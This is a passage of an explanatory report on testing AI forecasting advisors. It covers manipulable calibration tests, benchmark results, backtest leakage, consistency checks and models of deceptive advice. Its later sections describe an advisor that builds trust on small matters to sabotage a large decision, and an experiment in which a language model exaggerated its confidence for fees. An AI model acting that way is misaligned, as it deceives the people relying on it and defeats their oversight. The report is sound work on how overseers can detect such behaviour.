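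Olszewski and Sandroni sum up the difficulty using three properties that a tester would want. The test should almost always pass a true expert, it should not use forecasts about future periods, and an ignorant forecaster should not be able to count on passing. A test can have any two of these properties, but not all three. For example, a test that fails everybody has only the second and third.

### What it costs to get round the theorem

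Overseers can ask for forecasts about situations that never arise. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, require the forecaster to state in advance what it would forecast after every possible history. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, built a test whose proof does not need this assumption.

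Their tester first fixes an infinite list of outcome sequences that comes arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. Around each listed sequence, the tester draws a neighbourhood of sequences that begin the same way. The neighbourhoods are small enough that the forecaster's theory gives their union, excluding the listed sequences, a probability of at most 1/2. The tester then repeats this with smaller neighbourhoods for 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The forecaster fails if the actual sequence is not on the list but lies in some neighbourhood at every stage. If the theory is correct, the forecaster fails with probability zero. But a forecaster who picks theories at random is certain to fail on a topologically large set of sequences.

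For 20 migrations, a complete theory contains 1,048,575 forecasts, which no human expert would write out. With an AI advisor, an overseer could store a frozen copy and ask it for a forecast after any history. The main drawback of testing a complete theory is the time it takes. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni prove that even under such tests, an ignorant forecaster can choose any number of periods in advance and very probably avoid rejection for that long. This is because step 3 in the proof of Sandroni's theorem works just as well if the tester examines the whole rule. An overseer who has to decide by a fixed date therefore gains no protection from the extra forecasts.

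Another option is to assume that every migration has the same unknown chance of finishing on time, independently of the others. The forecaster must name that chance at the start and stick to it. After a thousand migrations, comparing the forecast with the fraction that finished on time will rule out most guesses. But the test also fails an expert who correctly believes that some migrations are riskier than others.

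*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) identifies which assumptions are strong enough. A set of permitted theories is testable exactly when some weighted average of them differs sufficiently from every theory in the set. The fixed-chance theories meet this condition. For example, an equal-weight average of a theory that gives every migration a 10% chance of success and one that gives every migration a 90% chance starts at 50% and rises to 82% after one success, whereas a fixed-chance theory never changes its forecast.

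If the manager also permits such averages, the impossibility result applies again to any finite record. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, studied processes in which the order of the outcomes carries no information, which are the averages of fixed-chance theories and their limits. They found a test that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate, but it requires infinite data.

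A tester can instead start with beliefs about which processes are likely to be generating the outcomes. In Stewart's *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009), the tester also makes forecasts, updating them as outcomes arrive. The expert passes if its forecasts eventually give the actual outcomes a higher probability than the tester's do, and if the two sets stay different enough. Without the second condition, an ignorant forecaster could make risky forecasts until it got ahead and then copy the tester's forecasts forever.

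An ignorant forecaster has no chance of passing this test, according to the tester's beliefs. A true expert passes unless the tester quickly learns the true probabilities without help, in which case the expert's advice was of little use. The guarantee depends on how accurate the tester's beliefs are, and some beliefs make a good test impossible. For example, if the tester is sure that one of two processes is at work and thinks them equally likely, an ignorant forecaster can pick one and have a 50% chance of being right.

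The last option relies on the forecaster's limited computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra in which the tester reads the outcomes as a number followed by its possible factors. A forecaster fails if the factors are correct and it had not given that sequence of outcomes a high probability. An ignorant forecaster can count on passing only if it can factor large numbers, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on ordinary computers.

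Migration records don't contain factoring problems, so the manager couldn't use this test. The result does show that faking knowledge can take far more computation than checking for it. But this protection weakens as the forecaster's computing power grows, and people are likely to want advice from systems that can compute far more than they can. Foster and Vohra conclude that when a forecaster passes a simple test and is vastly more complicated than that test, people should doubt its reliability.

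### Testing forecasters against one another

An overseer who can consult several forecasters can use a better test, *cross-calibration*, which Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*. It checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. Suppose one advisor gives each of 200 migrations a 40% chance of finishing on time, and another gives each of them 30%. The proportion that finish on time can't be close to both forecasts. If 78 of them (39%) do, the result counts against the second advisor, however good its overall calibration looks.

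A true expert passes this test with probability 1, whatever the others do. If a true expert is present, an ignorant forecaster is certain to fail, except on a topologically small set of true processes. It can pass only by staying close to the expert's forecasts from some point on, and it doesn't know in advance what those will be. There may be no fixed limit on how long the test takes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative testing of experts* gives a simpler test that compares how probable each of two forecasters made the actual outcomes. If one of them is informed, this simpler test identifies which one, to any desired precision, within a fixed time.

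Olszewski and Sandroni also have a negative result about comparing forecasters. As Foster and Vohra report it, if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can independently produce false forecasts that all pass. This is consistent with the positive result just described, which assumes that a true expert is present. There, the ignorant forecaster fails because it disagrees with the expert.

Feinberg and Stewart's result for the case with no true expert uses a stricter test. The frequency has to settle inside the interval that a forecaster named, and a frequency that settles on the boundary between two intervals counts for only one of them. Except on a topologically small set of outcome sequences, at most one ignorant forecaster can pass. But some true experts fail this test too. For example, if the true chance rises towards 10% without reaching it, an expert who correctly names the interval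 just below 10% can fail because the frequency settles at exactly 10%. The negative result applies only to tests that true experts almost always pass, so the two theorems are consistent.

The result for ignorant forecasters also holds only if they don't coordinate their random choices. If they do, they can act as one forecaster and pass together. This is a serious limitation for AI advisors, because copies of one model can behave like a single forecaster, and different models may share training data and so make the same mistakes.

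These comparisons also assume that everyone sees the outcome that both forecasters predicted. If one advisor recommends the new billing system and the other recommends keeping the old one, the company sees the result of only one plan. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) examines whether an observer can still tell which of two parties is better informed when one makes the decisions and the other only recommends. Averaging a suitable score over many decisions identifies the better-informed party if the two choose simultaneously, but no such score works in general if one responds to the other's choice.

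Even the positive result has a serious drawback, because the decision-maker now has a reason to choose whatever wins the test. With two options, no score that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and choosing at random would achieve that much.

### What beating a baseline shows

A proper score, such as the Brier score, has no natural pass mark. A perfect forecaster of fair coin tosses averages a Brier score of 0.25, and a poor forecaster of sunrises can do much better. The tester would have to know how unpredictable the events are to know what score an expert should get. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one forecaster alone.

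Comparison with a baseline can still show something that a pass on a calibration test can't. Let *Q*(*s*) be the probability that the baseline gave to the whole sequence of outcomes *s*, and *P*(*s*) the probability that the advisor gave it. If the baseline's probabilities are correct, the average value of the ratio *P*/*Q* is

$$\sum_s Q(s)\,\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)} = \sum_s P(s) = 1.$$

Since the ratio is never negative and averages 1, the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Randomising doesn't help, because this limit holds for every rule the forecaster might draw. So for any ignorant forecaster, there is at least one sequence on which the chance of a 20-fold ratio is no more than 5%. The natural logarithm of the ratio is the advisor's lead on the *logarithmic score*, a proper score equal to the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A 20-fold ratio is a lead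 of about 3.

This doesn't contradict Sandroni's theorem, because the test can fail an expert who is right. If the baseline is already correct, an advisor who agrees with it will never outscore it. The manager can reasonably accept this, since such an advisor has nothing to add.

The size of the lead matters, because Pomatto shows that an ignorant forecaster can almost guarantee a tiny one. Suppose the baseline treats ten migrations as fair coin tosses, so that all 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes are equally likely. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, gives it a probability of zero, and divides the probability equally among the other 1,023. The forecaster then has a 1,023/1,024 chance of beating the baseline, but when it does, the probability it gave the actual sequence is only about 1.001 times the baseline's.

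The quality of the baseline also matters. The forecaster that gives every migration a 70% chance would beat a baseline of 50% using only the overall rate at which migrations finish on time. A more useful baseline for the manager would be the best forecast available without the advisor, such as one based on the record of similar projects, adjusted for size.

The more advisors the manager tries, the more likely it is that one will get a lead by luck. If 20 ignorant advisors each independently have a 5% chance of a lucky lead, the chance that at least one gets it is 64%. Even a large, honest lead is evidence only about the kind of question in the record, so an advisor that forecasts well when little is at stake may still mislead the manager when the stakes are high.

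### How many resolved questions it takes

Return to the two calibrated forecasters from the example of 100 migrations, one that always says 70% and one that says either 90% or 40%. The second has a much better average Brier score, but on any one migration it can easily do worse:

| Second forecaster says | Outcome | Share of migrations | Second forecaster's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | On time | 54% | +0.08 |
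| 90% | Late | 6% | −0.32 |
| 40% | On time | 16% | −0.27 |
| 40% | Late | 24% | +0.33 |

The average lead is 0.06, and its standard deviation is about 0.21, more than three times as large. After ten migrations, the better forecaster would still be behind nearly one time in five. Suppose the manager wants at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The usual approximation for the number of independent questions is

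$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\text{variance of the lead}}{(\text{average lead})^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0438}{0.0036} \approx 96.$$

It takes many more questions to tell two advisors apart when their accuracy is closer. Suppose the true chance of each event is either 80% or 20%, and one advisor reports these chances exactly while the other reports 70% or 30%. Telling them apart takes about 500 questions. If the second advisor reports 75% or 25% instead, it takes about 2,000, because halving the error in the probabilities quadruples the number of questions needed.

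These figures assume that the questions are independent. If the migrations came in groups of eight that shared a vendor, and the leads within each group had a correlation of 0.3, the manager would need about 300 migrations instead of 96.

Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check. If an advisor reports a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the billing records when the true chance is 1 in 100, the manager would need about 3,800 migrations to distinguish it by Brier score from an advisor that reports the correct figure. About 38 of those migrations would destroy the records.

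## How accurate AI forecasters are, and how long-range forecasts are tested

The billing company's advisor has no record long enough for such comparisons, but AI forecasters in general have one. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuous test called ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI systems compete with ten professional forecasters, or "Pros".

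### The best AI forecasters of 2026

ForecastBench has two kinds of question, as Epoch AI explains. Market questions come from prediction platforms. Dataset questions come from a program that fills in templates from public databases, for example on share prices or armed conflicts. The scale, called the Brier Index, is

$$100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{average Brier score}}\right),$$

with an adjustment for how hard the questions were. Always saying 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

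In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi AI's system, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. On market questions, it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The AI company Lightning Rod published a snapshot of the overall scores, in which superforecasters ranked first with 69.3 and Lightning Rod's own model ranked fourth with 67.7.

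The gap between AI models and human superforecasters had been closing for some time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.117. A year later, a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102, which left superforecasters 0.017 ahead.

A clear weakness of the comparison is that its result depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so they and the newest AI systems have answered different questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

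Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. From January to April 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions, combined their forecasts and compared this "bot team" with the combined Pros. In the head-to-head score, zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative number means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gave the newest figures on 1 December:

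| Season | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot team's score | −11.3 | −8.9 | −17.7 | −20.0 | −1.25 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck, but that doesn't prove the teams are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros could still have had about a quarter of the lead they held in mid-2025.

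A manager is also more likely to consult one AI than a team of ten chosen for their results. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. By summer, only four Pros did. Adding weak bots to a team doesn't help, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition between individuals, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing agents. Ordinary chatbots are somewhat less accurate than these specialised systems. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best chatbots close to the combined forecast of Metaculus's users, but well below the Pros. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026)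 estimated that chatbots trail the specialised systems by about six months.

So the best AI systems are now roughly level with the best human teams on questions that resolve within a few months.

### Why tests on past questions mislead

Live tests are slow, so developers often use *backtests*, in which a model forecasts past events using only information from before a chosen date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak to the model.

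The model may have learned the answer in training. Developers publish a date after which a model's knowledge is supposed to stop, but they mean it as guidance for users. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of any meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. It is safer to test the model only on events from after its release.

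Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited to older pages. Some pages carry the wrong date, and others have changed since publication. Removing those pages isn't enough, because the engine ranks old pages using newer data. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American politics, although few people connected the date with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

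The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone testing an advisor in 2026 asks whether the old billing system will still be running in 2030. The tester can mark the answer now only if the system has already failed, so an advisor that knows it is taking a backtest can safely say no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers this way. In a third dataset, generated from news articles, simple classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly from patterns in the questions. The researchers showed that a model could have exploited these flaws, but had no proof that the flaws had raised any published score.

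Live tests prevent these leaks because nobody knows the answers yet, but an AI that can look up a market price can match the crowd by copying it. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the price and measuring how much its forecasts improve on it. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that copying fails when the market overreacts. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right.

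Luck can also decide which forecaster ranks first, because many questions depend on the same event. In September 2024, a forecaster answering a hundred questions about American policy in 2025 could have assumed that one candidate was certain to win the election. It would then have had about an even chance of an excellent score, one better than an honest forecaster could expect. If enough AI systems compete, the winner may well be one that was overconfident and lucky. Testing over several separate periods helps, as long as no single event dominates them all.

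A benchmark's mix of subjects matters too. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts. The billing manager would learn very little from a good score on those.

### Testing forecasts that will not resolve for years

An overseer can't score a forecast for 2036 until 2036, but can ask the advisor several related questions today and check whether the answers are consistent. If the advisor gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one of those numbers is wrong.

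The standard way to show what is wrong with such forecasts is to bet against them. Suppose the billing advisor gives the new system a 70% chance of being ready this year and, if it is ready, a 50% chance of getting through its first month-end. Together, these imply a 35% chance that the system will be ready and get through, but the advisor says 50% when asked for that probability directly.

Now suppose the advisor will buy or sell, at its own stated probabilities, tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. A trader sells it a ticket on "ready and gets through" for $0.50 and buys half a ticket on "ready" for $0.35. The trader also buys a ticket on "gets through" for $0.50, on the condition that the advisor refunds the price if the system isn't ready. The trader's gains and losses are:

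| Bet | Not ready | Ready, but fails at month-end | Ready and gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold: "ready and gets through" | +$0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Bought: half of "ready" | −$0.35 | +$0.15 | +$0.15 |
| Bought: "gets through", with refund | $0 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | +$0.15 | +$0.15 | +$0.15 |

The advisor loses 15 cents whatever happens, so the overseer can tell that its forecasts are faulty without waiting for the outcome.

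Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score. They treat a model's probabilities as prices in a market whose payouts follow the logarithmic score, and calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee. If the model gives probability *a* to an event and *b* to its opposite, the profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

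This value is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01, which the researchers set as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also off by 0.1, it is about 0.057, because the same error matters more when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

The researchers applied ten such checks to eight language models, with various prompts, and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. Even o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check on opposites more than half the time. The conditional-probability check from the billing example was the best predictor of accuracy. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news. The check on opposites was a much worse predictor, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively.

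The correlation of 0.92 probably overstates how well the method works, since it is the best result from ten checks on a small group of models. Combining all ten checks gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. General ability may explain part of the relationship, since models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. Errors on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 with the same Brier scores. Consistency therefore seems to help predict accuracy beyond what general ability explains, but by less than the best result suggests.

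A coherent forecaster can still be wrong, because the checks compare its forecasts only with each other and not with what actually happens. One that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the one on opposites. An advisor that assumed old software never fails could give perfectly coherent forecasts about the billing system that were all far too optimistic.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a model's forecasts by making them more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini a set of related questions and adjusted the answers to fit together better. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program targeted, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. If developers trained an advisor to pass the checks, passing would therefore be weaker evidence of its accuracy, just as a calibration test is weak evidence about a forecaster that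 knows the test. The researchers suggest having a second AI look for new checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

### Predicting the results of research

An AI developer might want an advisor to predict which of two research ideas will work before anyone spends months on them. Published experiments supply many test questions, but their results may be in the model's training data. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* therefore included a small test on unpublished ideas.

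*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested an AI system on 35 new ideas for prompting language models. An AI agent had proposed half of the ideas, and human experts the other half. Researchers carried out every idea, which took an average of 103.4 hours each. Each test question paired an idea with the existing method it was meant to beat, and the system had to predict which would perform better. Excluding ties, it was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%).

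This is weak evidence of skill, because someone tossing a coin would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. Chance is also a low baseline, since new ideas often fail and a person who always bet on the existing method might do better. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 63.6% from chance would take about 100 pairs, by the method used earlier for comparing forecasters, and so roughly 10,000 hours of expert work.

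*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) avoids the cost by collecting pairs of ideas and their scores from public leaderboards, then training small models to pick the winner. This supplies far more examples, but the results are already public, so tests on them must guard against the leaks that affect backtests. A developer could get cleaner evidence by having the advisor predict the results of experiments the company is about to run and would be paying for anyway.

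### Publishing reliability records by subject

An overseer would also benefit from knowing how accurate an advisor has been for other people. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for using AI to help people work out what to trust, includes a system for this called reliability tracking. As Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* summarizes it, users could easily look up how an actor's past statements on a topic had turned out, and would see warnings on actors with bad records.

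Sorting forecasting records by topic matters because a forecaster's skill varies between topics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives the example of *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that predicted the course of AI several years ahead. The essay's technical forecasts held up well, but its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. A single score for the whole essay would understate its accuracy on technical questions and overstate it on the others.

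The drawback of scoring each topic separately is that each has fewer forecasts. When Metaculus split its spring results by type of question, the bots were ahead on numerical questions (only 21) and behind on multiple-choice ones (only 9). Metaculus advised readers not to put much weight on the breakdown. An AI can easily forecast on hundreds of questions about software projects, which helps, but someone still has to choose fair questions and check the outcomes. The record would also have to include which version of the advisor made each forecast, since a new version may be better or worse than the one that earned the reputation.

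### From short-range questions to long-range ones

Most evidence about longer-range forecasts comes from human forecasters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

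In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on the 38 early-deadline questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters did no better overall than the experts, so their earlier success gave them no visible advantage on these subjects, even over three years. However, a comparison based on only 38 questions could easily have missed a modest advantage.

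The form of a question can affect an AI system's accuracy as much as a longer horizon does. Alexander reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The institute is now studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the result differs.

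Forecasters with good records can still be wrong about events without precedent, as forecasts of AI progress show. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. AI has also since solved one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one during the year.

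One such miss proves little, but Alexander reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests a fault in their methods. They may rely too heavily on the status quo. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo". This advice is sound for most tournament questions, because most things change little in a few months. It would also have worked for the billing advisor in each of the past twenty years, but it will fail in the year the old system breaks down.

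## When good advice on small matters precedes bad advice on a large one

A good record gives even less protection against an advisor that means to mislead than against honest mistakes, such as failing to predict a rare event. A deceptive advisor can give good advice until a decision comes along that is worth sabotaging. During the Second World War, German intelligence gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept its radios transmitting to Moscow. At first the messages included accurate and even important information. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, suggest that the Germans wanted to keep Moscow's trust until a false message would do the most damage.

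### Sobel's friend and enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (1985), by the economist Joel Sobel, provides the standard model of this problem. A decision-maker consults the same advisor about a series of decisions, some more important than others. The advisor is either a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The decision-maker doesn't know which, but learns after each decision whether the advisor's report was true.

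Ettinger and Jehiel use a version with simple payoffs, and two decisions are enough to show how it works. Suppose the billing manager asks the advisor two yes-or-no questions, and the second matters *w* times as much as the first. Before the advisor speaks, yes and no are equally likely to be the right answer to each.

1. The advisor knows the answer and reports yes or no. A friend always tells the truth.
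2. The manager chooses how far to commit, from 0 (certain of "no") to 1 (certain of "yes"). The loss is the squared distance between this choice and the true answer, multiplied by the importance of the decision. An enemy gains whatever the manager loses.
3. The manager learns the true answer. A false report exposes the enemy, so the manager ignores the second report, chooses 1/2 and loses *w*/4.
4. After a true report, the manager's trust may rise. If π was the probability that the advisor is a friend, and an enemy would have lied with probability *p*, the new probability is

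$$\pi' = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-p)}.$$

No decisions follow the second one, so an enemy that the manager still trusts will lie about it. The manager hedges against this, and the best hedge is a choice that differs from the report by 1 − π. The lie then causes the manager a loss of *w*π².

Now take the first decision, and suppose the manager expects even enemies to tell the truth about it. A lie would gain the enemy 1 now and *w*/4 later. The truth would gain it nothing now and *w*π² later. The enemy therefore does better by telling the truth if

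$$w\left(\pi^2 - \tfrac14\right) \ge 1.$$

If the manager starts out 90% sure that the advisor is a friend, an enemy tells the truth on the first decision when the second is at least 1.8 times as important. If the two are about equally important, the enemy lies on the first. In between, it chooses at random whether to lie. When the second decision is 1.4 times as important, for example, it lies about half the time, so a true first report raises the manager's trust from 90% to about 95%. Above 1.8, a friend and an enemy would both report truthfully, so a true report leaves trust at 90%. The manager therefore learns least from small decisions when a much larger one is coming.

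Economists have since studied many variations. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that the advisor usually builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys trust from then on.

### What twenty good reports are worth

The same updating rule shows how much a longer record is worth. Suppose the manager is 90% sure that the advisor is faithful, and the advisor then gives twenty good reports. A faithful advisor would certainly have done so. An unfaithful one that slips on 5% of small matters would have done so with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36. The manager's trust should rise to

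$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.36} \approx 0.96.$$

If an unfaithful advisor never slips on small matters, the twenty reports change nothing.

Suppose the next decision is a large one, on which a faithful advisor's advice would bring a gain and an unfaithful advisor's would bring a loss. A manager who follows the advice will at least break even on average if the loss is no more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the gain, where *p* is the manager's trust, meaning the probability that the advisor is faithful.

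| Chance that an unfaithful advisor slips on each small matter | Trust after 20 good reports | Largest ratio of loss to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 11 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 9 |

If a successful switch to the new billing system would save $1 million and a sabotaged one would cost $12 million, the manager should follow the advice in the first case but not in the other two. But the manager can't tell from the record which case applies. If half of all unfaithful advisors slip 5% of the time and the other half never do, no number of good reports can raise the acceptable ratio of loss to gain above 18, because good reports can rule out only the advisors who slip.

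### Advisors whose interests partly differ

Most advisors with an interest of their own neither fully share the decision-maker's goals nor fully oppose them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a single report from an advisor who wants a somewhat different decision than the decision-maker does. They found that the advisor will, in effect, reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

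Suppose the migration will need between 0 and 12 months of work, with all lengths equally likely. The manager wants to budget the right amount, but the advisor would prefer one month more. If the manager believed exact figures, the advisor would add a month to each. The most informative report that the manager can believe is either "under four months" or "over four months", and the manager would respond by budgeting two months or eight, respectively. If the true figure is four, the advisor would like a budget of five, which is equally far from two and eight, so it has no reason to misreport. If the advisor wanted only half a month extra, it could credibly distinguish three ranges (0–2, 2–6 and 6–12 months). If it wanted three or more extra months, nothing it said would be informative.

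Repeated dealings don't necessarily make an advisor honest, because an exaggerated forecast is harder to catch than a false answer. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that knows whether it will probably succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence. The user either pays the agent to do the task or does it without help. The agent collects the fee even if it fails, so only concern for its reputation keeps a strategic agent from exaggerating. In the two-period game, honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, because users who expected honesty would put any failure down to bad luck, and exaggerating wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation.

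Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and weight on future fees, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, playing the game raised its overconfidence from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The researchers calculated that 71% of the harm to a trusting user came from information lost from the reports, which a more sceptical user couldn't have recovered. The experiment calculated how a perfectly rational user would respond, and real people might respond differently.

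Human experts show a similar weakness. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020) describes a laboratory market in which reputation reduced the lies that investors could later detect but had no effect on lies that experts could deny.

### Chess with an advisor who may want the player to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes studying hostile advisors through chess. A player receives advice from one AI that is far better at chess. A random draw decides whether the advice is meant to make the player win or lose. The player knows the odds but not the result, and the odds of getting helpful advice are low enough that ignoring all of it would be better than following all of it.

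The proposal is to train the advisors and an AI player together, using the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The player picks a move before hearing the advice, and must then either keep that move or switch to a suggested one. This lets researchers see when advice changes a decision. They would look for the lowest probability that an advisor is friendly at which the player still acts on advice. A threshold of 20% would be better for overseers than one of 40%.

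A hostile advisor has a difficult job because obviously bad moves would expose it, while good moves offered to win trust might leave the player in a position strong enough to win without help. Even a friendly advisor may have to suggest a weaker move that the player can recognise as good, because the best move can look bizarre to a human.

Researchers would also have to avoid situations where even a small chance that the advisor is friendly justifies following its advice blindly. In an example from the 2020 version of the paper, a prize is behind one of *N* doors, and a player who knows nothing should follow the advisor whenever that chance exceeds 1/*N*. A player in a nearly lost chess position has a similar reason to follow the advice.

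Miller and colleagues describe another game with doors that closely matches Sobel's result. One door hides a large prize and another a small prize, and the player opens two doors in turn, with advice each time. A friendly advisor can prove itself by pointing to the large prize first. A hostile advisor won't copy it, because the trust it gained would only let it deny the player the small prize. If the game also has a trap that goes off only when opened second and takes away more than the large prize is worth, a hostile advisor will give away the large prize to set up the trap, so a friendly advisor can no longer prove itself.

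Volunteers have since tried a version of the chess game with human advisors, one honest and two deceptive, all stronger than the player. In the first game, the player beat the computer opponent but ended up 70% confident that one of the deceivers was the honest advisor. The deceivers had spent much of the game suggesting good moves to gain trust, which helped the player win. In the second game, a near-beginner who was short of time lost after making a capture that a deceiver recommended and the honest advisor called a horrible blunder. In a separate test on a single position, a player questioned one honest and one deceptive advisor, trusted the deceiver with 75% confidence, and turned a winning position into a losing one. Three amateur trials can't show how often deception works, and the near-beginner also had trouble with chess notation.

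Ettinger and Jehiel's laboratory experiment, with 417 participants, provides better evidence. Pairs played Sobel's game over twenty decisions, and the fifth decision counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a program that always told the truth. The rest were people who gained from the receiver's errors, and each had to send about ten false messages over the twenty decisions.

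About 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied on the fifth decision, twice the share that equilibrium theory predicts. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five decisions, against 292 for those who lied earlier. About half of the senders who still had a perfect record at the fifth decision lied on it, but receivers acted as if the chance of a lie were roughly 29%. Only 24% of receivers who had seen four true reports became more cautious at that point. In the last two games of a session, 30% of receivers who had already been deceived this way became cautious, compared with 3% of those who hadn't.

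### Limiting what one piece of advice can cost

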